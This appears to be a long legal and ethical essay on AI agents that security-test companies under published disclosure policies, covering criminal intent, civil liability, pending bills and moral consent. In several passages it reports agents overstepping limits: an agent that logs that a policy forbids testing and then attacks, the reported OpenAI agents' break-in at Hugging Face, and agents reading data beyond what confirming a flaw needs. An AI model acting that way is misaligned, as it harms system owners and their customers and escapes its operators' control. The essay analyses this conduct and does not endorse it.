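**The operator misread the policy.** Citigroup's program covers any asset the company owns but warns that it does not give permission to hack. An operator who reads the list and misses the warning is mistaken about what Citigroup allowed, and under *Ruan*'s reasoning may lack criminal intent. With BCG's terms, an operator might understand that the company only promises not to sue but wrongly conclude that the promise makes the access lawful. That is a mistake about the promise's legal effect, and mistakes about what the criminal law forbids are normally no excuse. The operator's best reply is that the mistake was about the effect of a private document, not about the CFAA itself, and courts sometimes accept that distinction.

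Price's statement that following McKinsey's policy "counts as explicit authorization" could reflect either kind of mistake or none, and it is impossible to tell which without the policy's text. His request for safe harbor after the test might suggest he had doubts, but it came too late to prove what he believed during the test. An honest belief that he was authorized would also help him under Britain's Computer Misuse Act, whose basic offense requires knowledge.

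**The operator never read the policy.** This operator may sincerely assume that every company with a disclosure policy welcomes testing. Because even a careless belief can be sincere, the prosecution would probably rely on willful blindness, which the law treats as equivalent to knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), which Alston & Bird cite, the Supreme Court held that a willfully blind defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Recklessness and negligence are not enough. The defendant had copied a competitor's deep fryer and then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling the lawyer about the copying.

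Someone new to security testing might not suspect anything. A professional would have a harder time claiming the same, because only about 18 of the 60 Fortune 100 companies that publish policies clearly authorize testing. It is less clear whether skipping the policy is a deliberate step. An operator who skips it to save time may only be careless, but one who instructs the agent not to report any restrictions it finds looks much more like the fryer company. CodeWall has not said whether anyone read McKinsey's policy before the launch, so its position could depend on evidence that only it has.

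**The agent misread the policy.** The operator told the agent to attack only systems whose owners permit it, but the agent misread one owner's policy. Since the agent is a tool, its mistaken belief does not count as anyone's state of mind. Criminal intent depends on whether the operator honestly believed that the agent would stay within the rules. An operator who had tested the agent on a range of policies and seen it read them correctly has a good defense to a criminal charge. The defense gets weaker as the errors increase. If tests showed that the agent misread one policy in fifty, an operator who sent it to 500 companies should expect about ten unauthorized break-ins. That is closer to intent than the UK institute's 8%, because the operator wants the agent to get into all 500 systems and is mistaken only about which owners have agreed.

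An agent can also read the policy correctly and attack anyway. Suppose its log contains the line "policy prohibits active testing" and the next line records an attack. If a human employee had written that, a court could attribute the knowledge to the company. It is much less clear whether a log line that no person has read counts as anyone's knowledge. But an operator who says it relied on the agent to read policies properly will have trouble persuading a jury to ignore what the agent read. Once a person sees that line, any further access is no longer a mistake.

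An operator can avoid much of this by having the agent quote the sentence that authorizes testing and wait for a person to approve it. That would take a few minutes per company and leave evidence of what the operator believed before the access began.

### The executive order and the Senate bill

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), does not fill the gap. The priority it sets applies only to people who use AI "to illegally access or damage a computer," so prosecutors must still prove an existing offense. The order's example about AI agents is narrower, covering data "subsequently used for a criminal or unlawful purpose." That fits a data thief more than a security startup, although the general instruction could include either. The order also calls for a clearinghouse to coordinate scanning for software flaws, so the administration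 evidently does not regard all automated testing as suspect.

A Senate bill would change the offense by making the operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. Graham (2026) reported on October 1, in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, had introduced it. A Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), calls it the AI Agent Accountability Act and describes it as an amendment to the CFAA. By that account, a developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards and knew or should have known that its agent could hack. An operator would be liable if it knew that the agent would recklessly cause damage or loss, though the summary leaves the exact mental state unclear. The US Attorney General and state attorneys general could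 bring cases.

The rule for developers would directly address the Hugging Face problem, because "should have known" does not require anyone to have intended a break-in. It could also apply very broadly, because nearly every leading model can now do some hacking. Most cases would therefore depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable, and a developer could face criminal charges for what is essentially negligence. Bailey doubts that an amendment would help, partly because laws like the CFAA are supposed to be technology-neutral.

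The bill has not become law, and its prospects are uncertain. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), Hawley's position puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House. The bill is easy to confuse with Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced on July 21. Warner cited the Hugging Face attack when he presented his bill, but its full title refers to access, gatekeepers and nondiscriminatory transfer, not hacking.

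If Congress passes the Hawley-Murphy bill, operators who use disclosure policies will need to check which state of mind the final text requires. A knowledge requirement would protect someone who honestly misread a policy. A recklessness standard might not protect an operator who sent an agent to hundreds of companies without checking whether the agent could read their policies.

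## Who pays for the harm

If an AI agent crashes a company's server during a test that the company's policy did not permit, the company can sue even if prosecutors charge nobody. It may have claims against the agent's operator, its developer or both. Customers whose records leaked may sue the operator, the developer and the company. These claims require different proof and make different parties pay.

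### What a victim can recover under the CFAA

To win a civil CFAA claim, the owner has to prove intentional access without authorization and, usually, at least $5,000 of loss within a year. That loss can include the cost of responding, investigating and restoring data, as well as revenue lost "because of interruption of service."

In *Ryanair DAC v. Booking.com B.V.* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware overturned the jury verdict against Booking.com over automated bookings behind Ryanair's login. The jury had awarded exactly $5,000, the legal minimum. McCarthy (2025), in *Court Overturns a Bad Jury Verdict Against Scraping*, calls that verdict indefensible because real losses would be unlikely to match the minimum to the cent, and blames a confusing jury instruction. Judge William Bryson reviewed each of Ryanair's claimed losses, which totaled about $177,000, and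 found evidence for at most $2,457.72.

| What Ryanair paid for | Claimed | What the judge decided |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Online identity checks | $9,912 | Not a loss, because passengers paid the fee |
| Customer service staff | $112,000 | No evidence of how much work came from Booking.com's false customer data |
| Hosting its bot-blocking software | $5,361.67 | Up to $2,457.72, because Ryanair had no cost figures for half the year |
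| Fees to its reservations provider | $49,234 | Not a loss, because Ryanair paid the same fee for every booking |

Bryson had told the jury that the cost of responding to an intrusion counts only if the response was directed at technological harm. That includes finding out how someone got in, but not how they profited. If McKinsey sued CodeWall, its forensics bill would probably count, but not the time its executives spent on the bad press.

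Ryanair also had to tie each cost to Booking.com rather than to other travel sites. That could be a problem for a company that many agents test at once. If the company spends $100,000 in a year on blocking unwanted agents, and 50 operators are equally responsible, each operator's share is $2,000. On that cost alone, the company might have no CFAA claim against any of them.

Damage was easier to prove than loss. Bryson accepted that a two-hour outage of currency conversion on the payment page was damage, even though passengers could still book flights. An agent that briefly disables one feature can therefore cause damage in the legal sense without costing the owner $5,000.

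Being outside the United States doesn't protect a defendant much either. Booking.com is Dutch and Ryanair is Irish, but Bryson applied the CFAA partly because Ryanair had sold about five million flights to US customers in 2023. CodeWall is unlikely to escape the statute just because it is in London.

### When another company did the accessing

Booking.com's vendor, Etraveli, booked the flights, so Booking.com had not entered Ryanair's website itself. Judge Bryson let the case go ahead on the theory that a company is liable if it directs, encourages or induces someone else to enter a website without authorization. The jury found that Booking.com had done so intentionally, but rejected a separate claim that Booking.com and Etraveli had conspired.

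Ryanair's trial lawyers, Donoghue and Fuga (2024), call this vicarious liability in *District Court Ruling Offers Insight into Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*. It is narrower than ordinary vicarious liability, which can hold an employer liable for an employee's act that the employer never wanted. It still matters because many companies hire others to do their scraping, as Proskauer notes. By the same reasoning, a company that pays a testing firm to break into strangers' systems can't avoid liability under the CFAA by having the firm run the agent.

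The theory might also apply to a developer that advertises its agent as a way to break into any company with a disclosure policy, but it is unlikely to apply to one that sells a general-purpose agent and forbids customers to hack with it. The CFAA rules out civil claims for the negligent design or manufacture of software, so a victim who thinks the developer designed the agent carelessly would have to sue under a different law.

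Ryanair has appealed to the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania. Booking.com wants the court to hold that Booking.com never violated the CFAA, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Ryanair DAC v. Booking.com* (2025). The Reporters Committee supports Booking.com because journalists also scrape websites and use test accounts. The Third Circuit does not appear to have ruled yet. The law firm Sidley reports that in August 2025 the court rejected CFAA claims against two employees who had broken their company's computer rules. The court may therefore be open to a narrow reading of the CFAA here too.

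### Carelessness and foreseeable harm

A negligence claim doesn't require proof that anyone intended to enter a computer. The victim has to show that the defendant owed it a duty of care, acted carelessly and so caused a kind of harm that a reasonable person would have foreseen. The defendant need not have foreseen exactly how the harm would happen. An operator that knows agents sometimes disrupt the systems they test can be liable for a crash even if nobody could have predicted which command would cause it.

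Alston & Bird suggest that whether an operator had the mental state the CFAA requires may depend on whether it could have foreseen that an agent given broad or vague instructions would break in. Foreseeability fits negligence better, because people can foresee a risk without intending the result. Most large companies' policies don't clearly authorize testing, so an operator that sends an agent to companies merely because they have policies should expect some of them to object. A sincere belief that they all agreed might defeat a criminal charge, but it would not make the operator's failure to check reasonable. An operator that read the policy and emailed the owner about an unclear sentence would have a good defense even if it misinterpreted the sentence.

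A developer can also be negligent, for example if it knows its agent tends to ignore limits and sells it without warning buyers. The victim would have to prove that a better design or a warning would have prevented the harm, which will often require the developer's test records.

The bigger obstacle may be the type of harm. Under the economic loss rule, American courts often refuse to make a careless stranger pay for purely financial losses. An online shop's lost sales during an outage could therefore count as losses under the CFAA but not in a negligence claim. States differ on the exceptions to the rule and on whether corrupted data is property damage. Customers whose records leaked may also struggle to show that they have suffered any harm yet if nobody has misused the records.

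### Why software is not an employee

An employer normally pays for harm that an employee carelessly causes on the job, even if the employer did nothing wrong. This rule doesn't carry over to AI agents under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, which says that a computer program cannot be a legal agent because it is not a person. The Restatement treats programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when the programs malfunction unexpectedly. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) notes that Idaho and Utah have passed statutes that deny AI personhood.

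Treating an AI agent as a tool can help its operator, because the victim then has to find a person who was careless. If the agent were an employee, the victim would only have to prove that the agent itself had behaved carelessly.

Mukherjee and Chang worry that there may be no one who can be held liable. In their example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates further agents that copy huge amounts of protected material. Nobody can sue the software. The user gave a lawful, general instruction, and the developer can say that it made a tool with many legitimate uses. Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts use the agent's observable features as evidence about the people behind it. Courts would treat its pursuit of goals as a proxy for intent, its predictions for foresight, and its safety design for the standard of care.

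The safety design seems the most useful of these in a disclosure policy case, because it records decisions people made, such as whether to block commands that delete data. The agent's pursuit of goals is much weaker evidence, because an agent may have kept trying to get into a database that its operator had told it to avoid.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* describes a more radical proposal to place legal duties on AI agents without giving them rights. A court could then find that the agent itself had broken the law. That might make it easier to describe what went wrong, but an agent has no money, so the victim would still have to collect from a person or company.

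### Contracts, platforms and unclear policies

An owner can win a contract claim without proving that the operator acted intentionally or carelessly. If the operator accepted a program's rules and its agent broke them, the operator owes the owner for losses that were foreseeable when they made the agreement, up to any cap in the terms. This is often the owner's simplest claim if the owner can prove that the operator agreed to the rules.

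The contract normally gives no rights to customers whose records leaked, and the owner usually has no contract with the agent's developer. The operator has one, but software terms commonly limit what the developer owes. They may also contain an indemnity, which requires the operator to repay the developer if an outsider sues the developer. An individual who rents an agent for her own project is its operator and faces the same claims as a company, but she probably has less money and no lawyer to review the indemnity.

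A bounty platform such as HackerOne is unlikely to have to pay. Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people post, probably covers a policy the system owner wrote. The platform would have less protection for its own mistakes. If it turned a written scope into a downloadable list and accidentally added a server the owner had excluded, an operator whose agent followed the list could reasonably argue that the platform should share the cost. The platform's terms might limit how much it owes.

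An owner that publishes an unclear policy will rarely have to compensate an operator for it, but the policy can reduce what the owner recovers. A judge might interpret the unclear text against the owner because the owner wrote it, or a jury might find the owner partly at fault. The owner's customers can also sue it for failing to protect their records adequately. Their case would be stronger if the policy invited strangers to test a live database and never told them to stop if they reached personal data.

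### What public bodies have done

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, regards agents as tools of the companies that use them. At a Reuters event on September 25, 2026, its chair, Andrew Ferguson, criticized companies for describing agents as if they were people. "If someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it," he said, nobody asks what to do about the tool. Ferguson wants to apply existing law before Congress passes new laws. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* also cites reports that the FTC has opened a formal investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR.

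Zweifel-Keegan thinks Ferguson's emphasis on audit trails amounts to a de facto federal standard, under which companies must log who authorized each task and within what limits. Keeping these logs is prudent, but an official's remarks at an event do not bind companies or courts. Victims also can't sue under the FTC Act themselves. Ferguson has been more protective of developers whose customers misuse a product. In 2024 he dissented when the FTC penalized Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews, and the agency withdrew that order after he became chair. Together, his positions put responsibility mainly on the company that gives the instruction.

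Since January 1, 2026, California's AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil suit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law doesn't create a new claim, and defendants can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else shares the blame. In a California civil suit, CodeWall could not escape liability by arguing that its agent had chosen McKinsey, but it could still argue that McKinsey's policy allowed the test.

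On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The complaint, *The People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, brings claims for unfair competition and public nuisance, neither of which requires proof that anyone at OpenAI meant to enter Hugging Face's computers. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. He also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number could be powerful evidence of foreseeability, though much depends on how serious the incidents were and how many came before July.

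Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, pay civil penalties and give up profits from the practices he calls risky. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found. The case is at an early stage, and California's claims are still allegations. Even if California wins, Hugging Face would probably have to bring its own claim to recover its costs.

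Members of Congress have proposed going further with the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes it as a minimum that states could exceed, with civil penalties for violations. The act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). It was still a discussion draft on December 4. Its effect on victims would depend on whether the final text lets them sue and whether they must prove that the developer was careless.

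A Senate draft could override AB 316, depending on its wording. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that in September, negotiators wanted to create a legal duty of care for AI companies but also to override state AI laws.

### Operators or developers

The argument for making operators pay is that they decide to use the agent, pick its targets and keep what it earns. They can also read a policy in a few minutes, while a developer with thousands of customers can't check every policy the customers' agents might rely on, and may not know which companies those agents are testing.

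The RISE Act, a 2025 Senate bill, follows similar reasoning. As VentureBeat describes it, a developer would get a safe harbor from lawsuits in exchange for publishing its evaluation methods, known failures and other details about its model. Doctors and lawyers who used the model would remain liable to their patients and clients. The developer would lose its protection if it acted recklessly or took more than 30 days to update its documents after finding a new flaw.

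People who want developers to pay reply that operators can't retrain the model or see most of its test results. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, has drafted a model state law that treats advanced AI models as products and their developers as manufacturers, unless somebody else has substantially altered the model. The law would also authorize joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect the full damages from one responsible party and leaves that party to recover the others' shares from them.

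A second model law from the Future of Life Institute would make developers pay for catastrophic harm and would exempt the businesses and individuals who use their models. It would also void contracts that force others to indemnify the developer. Under its full text, victims would not have to prove "negligence, defect, or absence of human control." Gabriel Weil had already argued for strict liability, which means paying without proof of fault, in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (2024). But the model law covers only catastrophes, so it would not help a retailer with one crashed server.

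The developer is also more likely to have the money to pay. A large judgment could bankrupt an operator as small as CodeWall. Making the developer pay would protect the victim, and the developer could recover the cost through higher prices. Careful customers would then pay more because of reckless ones, unless the developer could tell them apart.

The operator should usually pay first for mistakes about disclosure policies, because it can avoid most of them with little effort by reading the policy and giving the agent a list of permitted systems. The argument for charging the developer is much stronger when the operator did both and the agent ignored the list. The California suit will not settle how to divide the cost between operator and developer, because OpenAI both built and ran the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

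### A crashed server and $200,000 in costs

Suppose a retailer's policy says only that it welcomes good-faith security research. A small testing firm sends a commercial AI agent to the retailer's website. The agent exploits a flaw, crashes a server and copies customers' records to a page that anyone can read. The retailer spends $20,000 on investigation and repairs, spends another $20,000 notifying customers, and loses $60,000 in sales. Criminals use the records to steal $100,000 from customers.

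The table shows who ends up bearing the $200,000 under each claim taken alone, assuming a court finds that the policy did not authorize the test. For the negligence claim, the further assumptions are that the court allows claims for financial losses and that the jury assigns 50% of the fault to the operator for not asking what the policy covered, 20% to the developer because the agent exceeded a limit on its requests, and 30% to the retailer for its vague policy and weak security.

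| Claim | Operator | Developer | Retailer | Customers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retailer sues under the CFAA | $80,000 | $0 | $20,000 | $100,000 |
| Retailer sues for breach of contract | $100,000 | $0 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Retailer and customers sue for negligence | $100,000 | $40,000 | $60,000 | $0 |
| The same negligence suits, but the retailer has promised not to sue the operator | $50,000 | $40,000 | $110,000 | $0 |

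Under the CFAA, the retailer recovers its repair costs and lost sales. The table leaves out the cost of notifying customers because notification is not technical repair or investigation, but another court might include it. If the operator honestly believed that the policy authorized the test, it might owe nothing under the CFAA, and the retailer would bear the whole $100,000. That belief would not defeat the contract claim, which assumes that the operator accepted the program's rules and that those rules set no cap.

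In a negligence claim, the retailer recovers only 70% of its $100,000 loss because it was 30% at fault. The customers were not at fault, so they recover their full loss, including $30,000 from the retailer. If the developer's terms include an enforceable indemnity, the operator must also reimburse the developer's $40,000, which raises the operator's total to $140,000. If the operator is bankrupt and each defendant owes only its own share, the customers lose $50,000. Under joint and several liability, they could collect that $50,000 from the developer or the retailer instead.

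A promise not to sue, if it covers this test, removes the retailer's claims against the operator under all three laws. In the negligence case, the retailer then bears the $50,000 loss that the operator would otherwise have reimbursed. The operator still owes customers $50,000, because the retailer can't waive customers' claims. The retailer can also still sue the developer, unless the promise also covers the developer. A full safe harbor would divide the money the same way and also help the operator against a prosecutor.

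If the retailer had made either protection conditional on not disrupting service or on stopping when personal data was found, the operator could lose that protection by breaking the condition. The retailer could then sue for its full losses.

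## Whether a published policy can be moral consent

A court can decide who pays for a break-in without deciding whether anyone did anything morally wrong. An operator might escape a CFAA claim because the owner lost less than $5,000, yet still have treated the owner badly. The moral question is whether the owner agreed to what the AI agent did, and whether that agreement was enough to make it permissible.

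### What consent does

Consent changes what other people may do. In *Was the Frog Prince Sexually Molested?* (2005), the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd writes that it can turn a trespass into a dinner party. The guests walk in and eat, as intruders might, but the host has agreed to it. Likewise, an AI agent might send the same commands to a company's database whether its operator is a tester or a thief.

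Philosophers disagree about what the host must do to consent. Hurd thinks consent is a state of mind in which a person chooses for herself that somebody else do something. She thinks it matters because it is an exercise of the will, and people can will things without saying so. A paralyzed person who cannot speak can still welcome a touch, and Hurd thinks it would be cruel to deny that this is consent. Tom Dougherty once argued that consent must be communicated, as a promise must. Alexander, Hurd and Westen (2016) reply in *Consent Does Not Require Communication* that promises must be communicated but consent need not be.

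In *The Scope of Consent*, Dougherty (2021) defends the more moderate view that consent is behavior expressing a person's will about how someone else acts. The other person doesn't have to understand the behavior, but private willingness isn't enough. In one of the book's examples, a car owner would happily let others use the car but has never told anyone, so a stranger who breaks in and takes it for a drive acts without consent. A company whose security staff would love a free test, but which has published nothing, is in the same position as the car owner.

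Disclosure policies can raise the opposite problem, because the text may express permission that nobody at the company meant to give. Hurd discusses a woman who held out her arm in a vaccination line without realizing she was about to be injected. Hurd thinks the doctor violated her rights, and that his reasonable belief that she had agreed excuses him but doesn't make the injection right. An operator who relies on a template that a company adopted without reading might similarly be blameless and still have wronged the company. On Dougherty's view, the operator may have done nothing wrong if the evidence supported reading the policy as permission.

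Dougherty's view suits companies better, because a company has no single mind to consult. The engineer who wrote the policy may have wanted tests, the lawyer who approved it may have hoped nobody would run any, and the chief executive may never have heard of it. The published text is the closest thing to a decision by the company, which can change it at any time.

### Consent given in advance to strangers

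Grimmelmann (2016), in *Consenting to Computer Use*, takes a similar view of the law. He treats authorization under the CFAA as the owner's consent, and separates what the owner expressed (factual consent) from what courts treat as consent (legal consent). A computer's owner is usually absent when a visitor acts, so they have to consent in advance, like someone who leaves a key under the mat. The visitor then has to work out the limits of that consent. In *Mitchum v. State*, an Alabama case from 1871, a storekeeper left out a box of matches for customers to light their pipes. Mitchum took the whole box, which was theft, although taking one match would have been fine.

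Orin Kerr (2016) explains in *Norms of Computer Trespass* that visitors to land work out such limits from shared norms about what kind of place they are entering, which way in they may use, and who may use it. Customers may enter a shop through an unlocked door, but not through an open window or a chimney. Under the same norms, two visitors to the same spot can have different permissions. In *Florida v. Jardines*, the Supreme Court accepted that anyone may walk up to a front door and knock, but held that police officers who brought a drug-sniffing dog had gone beyond that permission.

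Kerr thinks online norms are still too unsettled to give such clear answers. He wants courts to choose the best rule in the meantime, and proposes asking whether the visitor got past an authentication requirement. Grimmelmann objects that Kerr uses norms both to find out what an owner agreed to and to decide what the law should allow whether or not the owner agreed. The criticism is fair, and it matters for ethics too. A court may have good reasons to let a scraper visit a public website after the owner has told it to stay away, but the owner still hasn't agreed.

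Ordinary people also seem to distinguish acting without permission from serious wrongdoing. In a survey by Matthew Kugler that Kerr cites, 593 American adults rated how authorized various computer users were, from one (not at all) to six (very much). An employee who checked the weather on a work computer for personal reasons averaged only 2.32, the highest of any scenario, yet 60% thought he deserved no punishment.

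### Whether an invitation to everyone includes software

The legal case for covering AI agents is that the permission goes to the operator, who is a member of the public. A moral objection remains, because the policy's author probably pictured people who use judgment and know when to stop.

But what the author pictured does not settle the matter. In Woodard's *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent*, a host who thinks a friend's dog is a golden retriever says, "Please, bring your dog!" The dog is a Labrador. The invitation still covers it, even if the host privately wanted no Labradors, because the public meaning of the words counts for more than the private intention.

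The difference between a person and an AI agent may matter more than the difference between two breeds of dog. If the friend's dog attacked strangers, "bring your dog" would not cover it, since the friend would know the host would object. Many policies tell testers to stop when they reach personal data, so the owners are relying on testers to notice it. The invitation should cover an agent that reliably notices such data and stops, but an operator who has no good reason to think an agent will stop can't assume that the owner would accept the agent.

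A company's later behavior is also evidence of whether it consents. Grimmelmann imagines a website whose terms ban anyone under 18. Tens of thousands of minors sign up over five years, giving their true birth years, and the owner knowingly does nothing. He concludes that the owner has consented to their use of the site. A company that spends a year accepting reports labeled as the work of AI agents, and leaves its policy unchanged, has done something similar. If it has never knowingly received such a report, its silence is much weaker evidence of consent.

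### Employees and customers who agreed to nothing

A company can agree to a test of its own system, but the system may hold messages and records about people who never agreed. Hurd (2024) notes in *The Normative Force of Consent* that consent can remove an obligation without being enough to make an act moral. If McKinsey's policy did permit CodeWall's test, McKinsey would have no grounds to complain about it, but a consultant whose search history the agent read might.

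Applied strictly, this objection would rule out too much. Companies hire penetration testers who sometimes see customers' records, and few people think every customer must give permission first. One explanation is hypothetical consent. Doctors may give an unconscious accident victim a blood transfusion because most people would want it, although a Jehovah's Witness can refuse in advance with a medical bracelet. Most customers would presumably accept a stranger briefly seeing one record if that was the only way to discover that criminals could read them all.

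Grimmelmann also describes a sports fan who stands in a stadium exit shouting that he does not consent to be touched. The crowd may still brush past him, because nobody could leave a stadium otherwise, but nobody may punch him. Seeing a record that appears on the screen while confirming a flaw is like brushing past the fan. Reading employees' search histories after the flaw is confirmed is closer to punching him, since it adds little to the proof and few employees would have agreed to it.

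A hired tester is also easier to hold to account, because the company knows who it is and can bind it to secrecy by contract. An agent's operator may be unknown to the company, and the agent may send what it reads to an AI developer's servers. Zhang and Xu (2026) argue in *Delegation Rights* that the provider of an agent working inside people's online accounts has too little reason to prevent privacy leaks, because others bear some of the harm. These concerns limit how much an agent may read, even if the policy sets no limit, but they don't make every test under a public policy wrong.

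### Ten researchers and ten thousand agents

Suppose ten researchers a year test a company under its policy. Each reads one customer's record to confirm a flaw and sends a report that takes 20 minutes to check. In total, strangers see ten records, and checking the reports takes about half a working day. If 10,000 agents do the same, each behaves no worse than the researchers did, but strangers see 10,000 records, and checking the reports would take one employee about 83 weeks.

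*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that laws written for people may be inadequate when AI systems do normally harmless things at superhuman speed or scale. Pattison and colleagues give the example of TomWikiAssist, an AI agent that began editing and writing Wikipedia articles in March 2026. Volunteers soon flagged it and the site banned it, but hundreds of such agents might overwhelm the volunteers.

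The matchbox case covers only part of this problem. An operator who sends 10,000 agents to one company has taken the whole box. But if 10,000 operators send one agent each, each has taken a single match, and it seems wrong to call the last operator a trespasser because of what the others did without its knowledge. The owner can fix this by changing the invitation, for example by capping the number of tests or pausing the program. Operators then have a duty to check the current policy before each test.

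The agent's developer could do more than any single operator. It may be able to see that thousands of its customers' agents are testing the same company, and could arrange for one of them to report a flaw on behalf of all. A developer that can see this and does nothing bears much of the blame for the flood of duplicate reports, even if every customer has permission.

### When the flaw is dangerous

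Another argument is that consent isn't needed when enough is at stake. A passer-by who smells gas may break a stranger's window to rescue the people inside. Similarly, patients are safer if an agent checks a hospital's drug pumps and discovers that anyone on the internet can send them commands.

However, the passer-by smelled the gas before breaking the window, while the agent usually has to break in to learn whether there is any danger. Hurd would call an act justified only if we would want the person to do it again if we could go back in time. A break-in that saved patients might pass that test in hindsight, but the operator has to decide beforehand. If one hospital in a hundred has such a flaw, the operator has to defend 100 break-ins, including the 99 that found nothing and may have disturbed fragile equipment.

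The accident victim is a poor comparison here too. Doctors treat the victim without asking because the victim can't answer and can't wait. A hospital with a security contact can usually answer, and a company that forbids testing, as UnitedHealth does, has already refused, like the patient with the bracelet.

The argument is much stronger if the agent comes across the danger without breaking in, the owner does not reply, and somebody is likely to get hurt soon. A small intrusion then seems justified, such as reading enough of an exposed file to learn whom to warn. Repairing the system uninvited is harder to justify, because a bad repair could cause the harm the agent was trying to prevent. Laws like Belgium's are a better way to allow searches for hidden dangers, because a legislature, rather than each operator, has decided how much uninvited testing is worth the risk.

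### Whether to act, ask the operator or ask the owner

Suppose a policy welcomes "security research on our products" but does not mention the company's customer service chatbot. A 2016 reply to Grimmelmann on the legal blog Written Description raises the question of how a user is supposed to know in advance what an owner will consent to in a borderline case like this.

Dougherty answers that the visitor has a duty to investigate. An act falls within someone's consent only if the evidence, including any the visitor had a duty to collect, supports interpreting the consent to cover that act. The higher the stakes, the more the visitor has to check. Woodard objects that this is very demanding and gives little guidance in messy real cases, where the two sides will disagree about what is reasonable. The duty is less demanding for AI agents, which can read a policy, the terms of service and the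 list of permitted systems in seconds.

*Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent* (Ichikawa 2022) raises a different objection. A neighbor asks to have a few friends over in your yard while you are away. You nod and say yes, but a passing train drowns out your words. Under Dougherty's principle, your consent doesn't cover the gathering, because the neighbor's evidence isn't good enough. Ichikawa thinks you did consent, and that a neighbor who fails to check commits a separate wrong by being careless about your rights. That seems right, and it means that an agent that guesses correctly about the chatbot has still acted carelessly. Its operator shouldn't treat the lucky guess as evidence that the agent reads policies well.

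Whom the agent should ask depends on what is unclear. The operator can explain the purpose of the test and say whether they have a private agreement with the company. But the operator can't give the company's permission, so an instruction to go ahead doesn't settle whether the chatbot is in scope. The agent or its operator has to ask the company about that.

The agent may act without asking if any visitor could do the same thing and a mistake would do little or no harm, such as opening the chatbot's public page. It should ask before sending messages designed to break the chatbot. If the company doesn't reply, the agent should leave the chatbot alone. Grimmelmann's default is that an owner who hasn't expressed consent hasn't given it, and his example is a laptop left open in a Starbucks.

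Asking also causes problems at scale, because 10,000 questions would swamp a security team almost as badly as 10,000 reports. Owners could prevent most of these questions by answering the common ones in a form that software can read.

### Agents that follow the law and rules that agents can read

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents in high-stakes settings should have legal duties, and that developers should build them to refuse to break the law, even when their operators order them to. It contrasts such agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when that serves the operator, like a drug smuggler who carefully obeys traffic laws. An AI henchman might respect disclosure policies only at companies likely to sue.

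O'Keefe and colleagues base part of their argument on agency law. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that this law rests on the assumption that people who act for others must still obey the law themselves, which stops those they act for from profiting by passing harm on to outsiders. O'Keefe and colleagues also argue that democratically enacted laws are an especially legitimate guide for AI in a democratic society. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes an emerging field, legal alignment, that studies whether and why AI agents should obey the law.

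O'Keefe and colleagues would let agents take some legal risks rather than require them to obey every law perfectly. They think the case for requiring agents to follow the law is strongest where agents exercise government power, and are unsure when to require it elsewhere. The main difficulty for disclosure policies is that a test's legality often depends on an unclear sentence that no court has interpreted. A strict agent would refuse many useful tests, while a lenient one would go ahead whenever a test was probably legal. Even an agent that obeyed the law perfectly could wrong employees and customers if the law let the owner give permission without their consent.

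Pattison and colleagues want new norms for the web, because existing laws and terms of service predate AI agents. They propose three principles:

- People should normally be able to use an agent for anything they are entitled to do on a website themselves.
- Agents should identify themselves and show that someone has authorized them, and websites should disclose which agents they allow or block, and why.
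- Websites should restrict agents only to prevent concrete harms, and by the least restrictive means.

The disclosure principle is the most useful for security testing. A stranger has no right to attack a database without the owner's permission, so the right to use an agent matters only once the owner has permitted the attack. But owners could apply the disclosure principle by publishing, in a standard format, which systems agents may test, how fast they may send requests and what they must do when they find personal data.

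Website owners object that they should not have to justify whom they let onto their own machines. Agents can also be expensive to serve. Some platforms told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering one question may generate 20 times as much traffic as a person. The reply is that owners may restrict agents to control such costs, and that the law already protects screen readers and ad blockers, which also change how people use a site. This is a decent argument for shopping agents but not for hacking, because an owner doesn't need a reason to refuse a break-in.

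Zhang and Xu suggest a compromise for agents that work inside people's accounts. Under it, a website could not turn away a certified agent merely for being automated. To qualify, the agent would have to be auditable, respect rate limits and collect as little data as possible, among other things. A similar certificate could help security teams tell testers from thieves, but it would not show that a particular company had agreed to a test.

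A standard format could also make refusal too easy. Grimmelmann warns that owners are tempted to ban even conduct they don't mind, so that they can object later to whatever they dislike. A cautious lawyer might mark every box "no". Agents that follow the rules would then stay away, and the company would hear about its flaws only from agents that break the rules.

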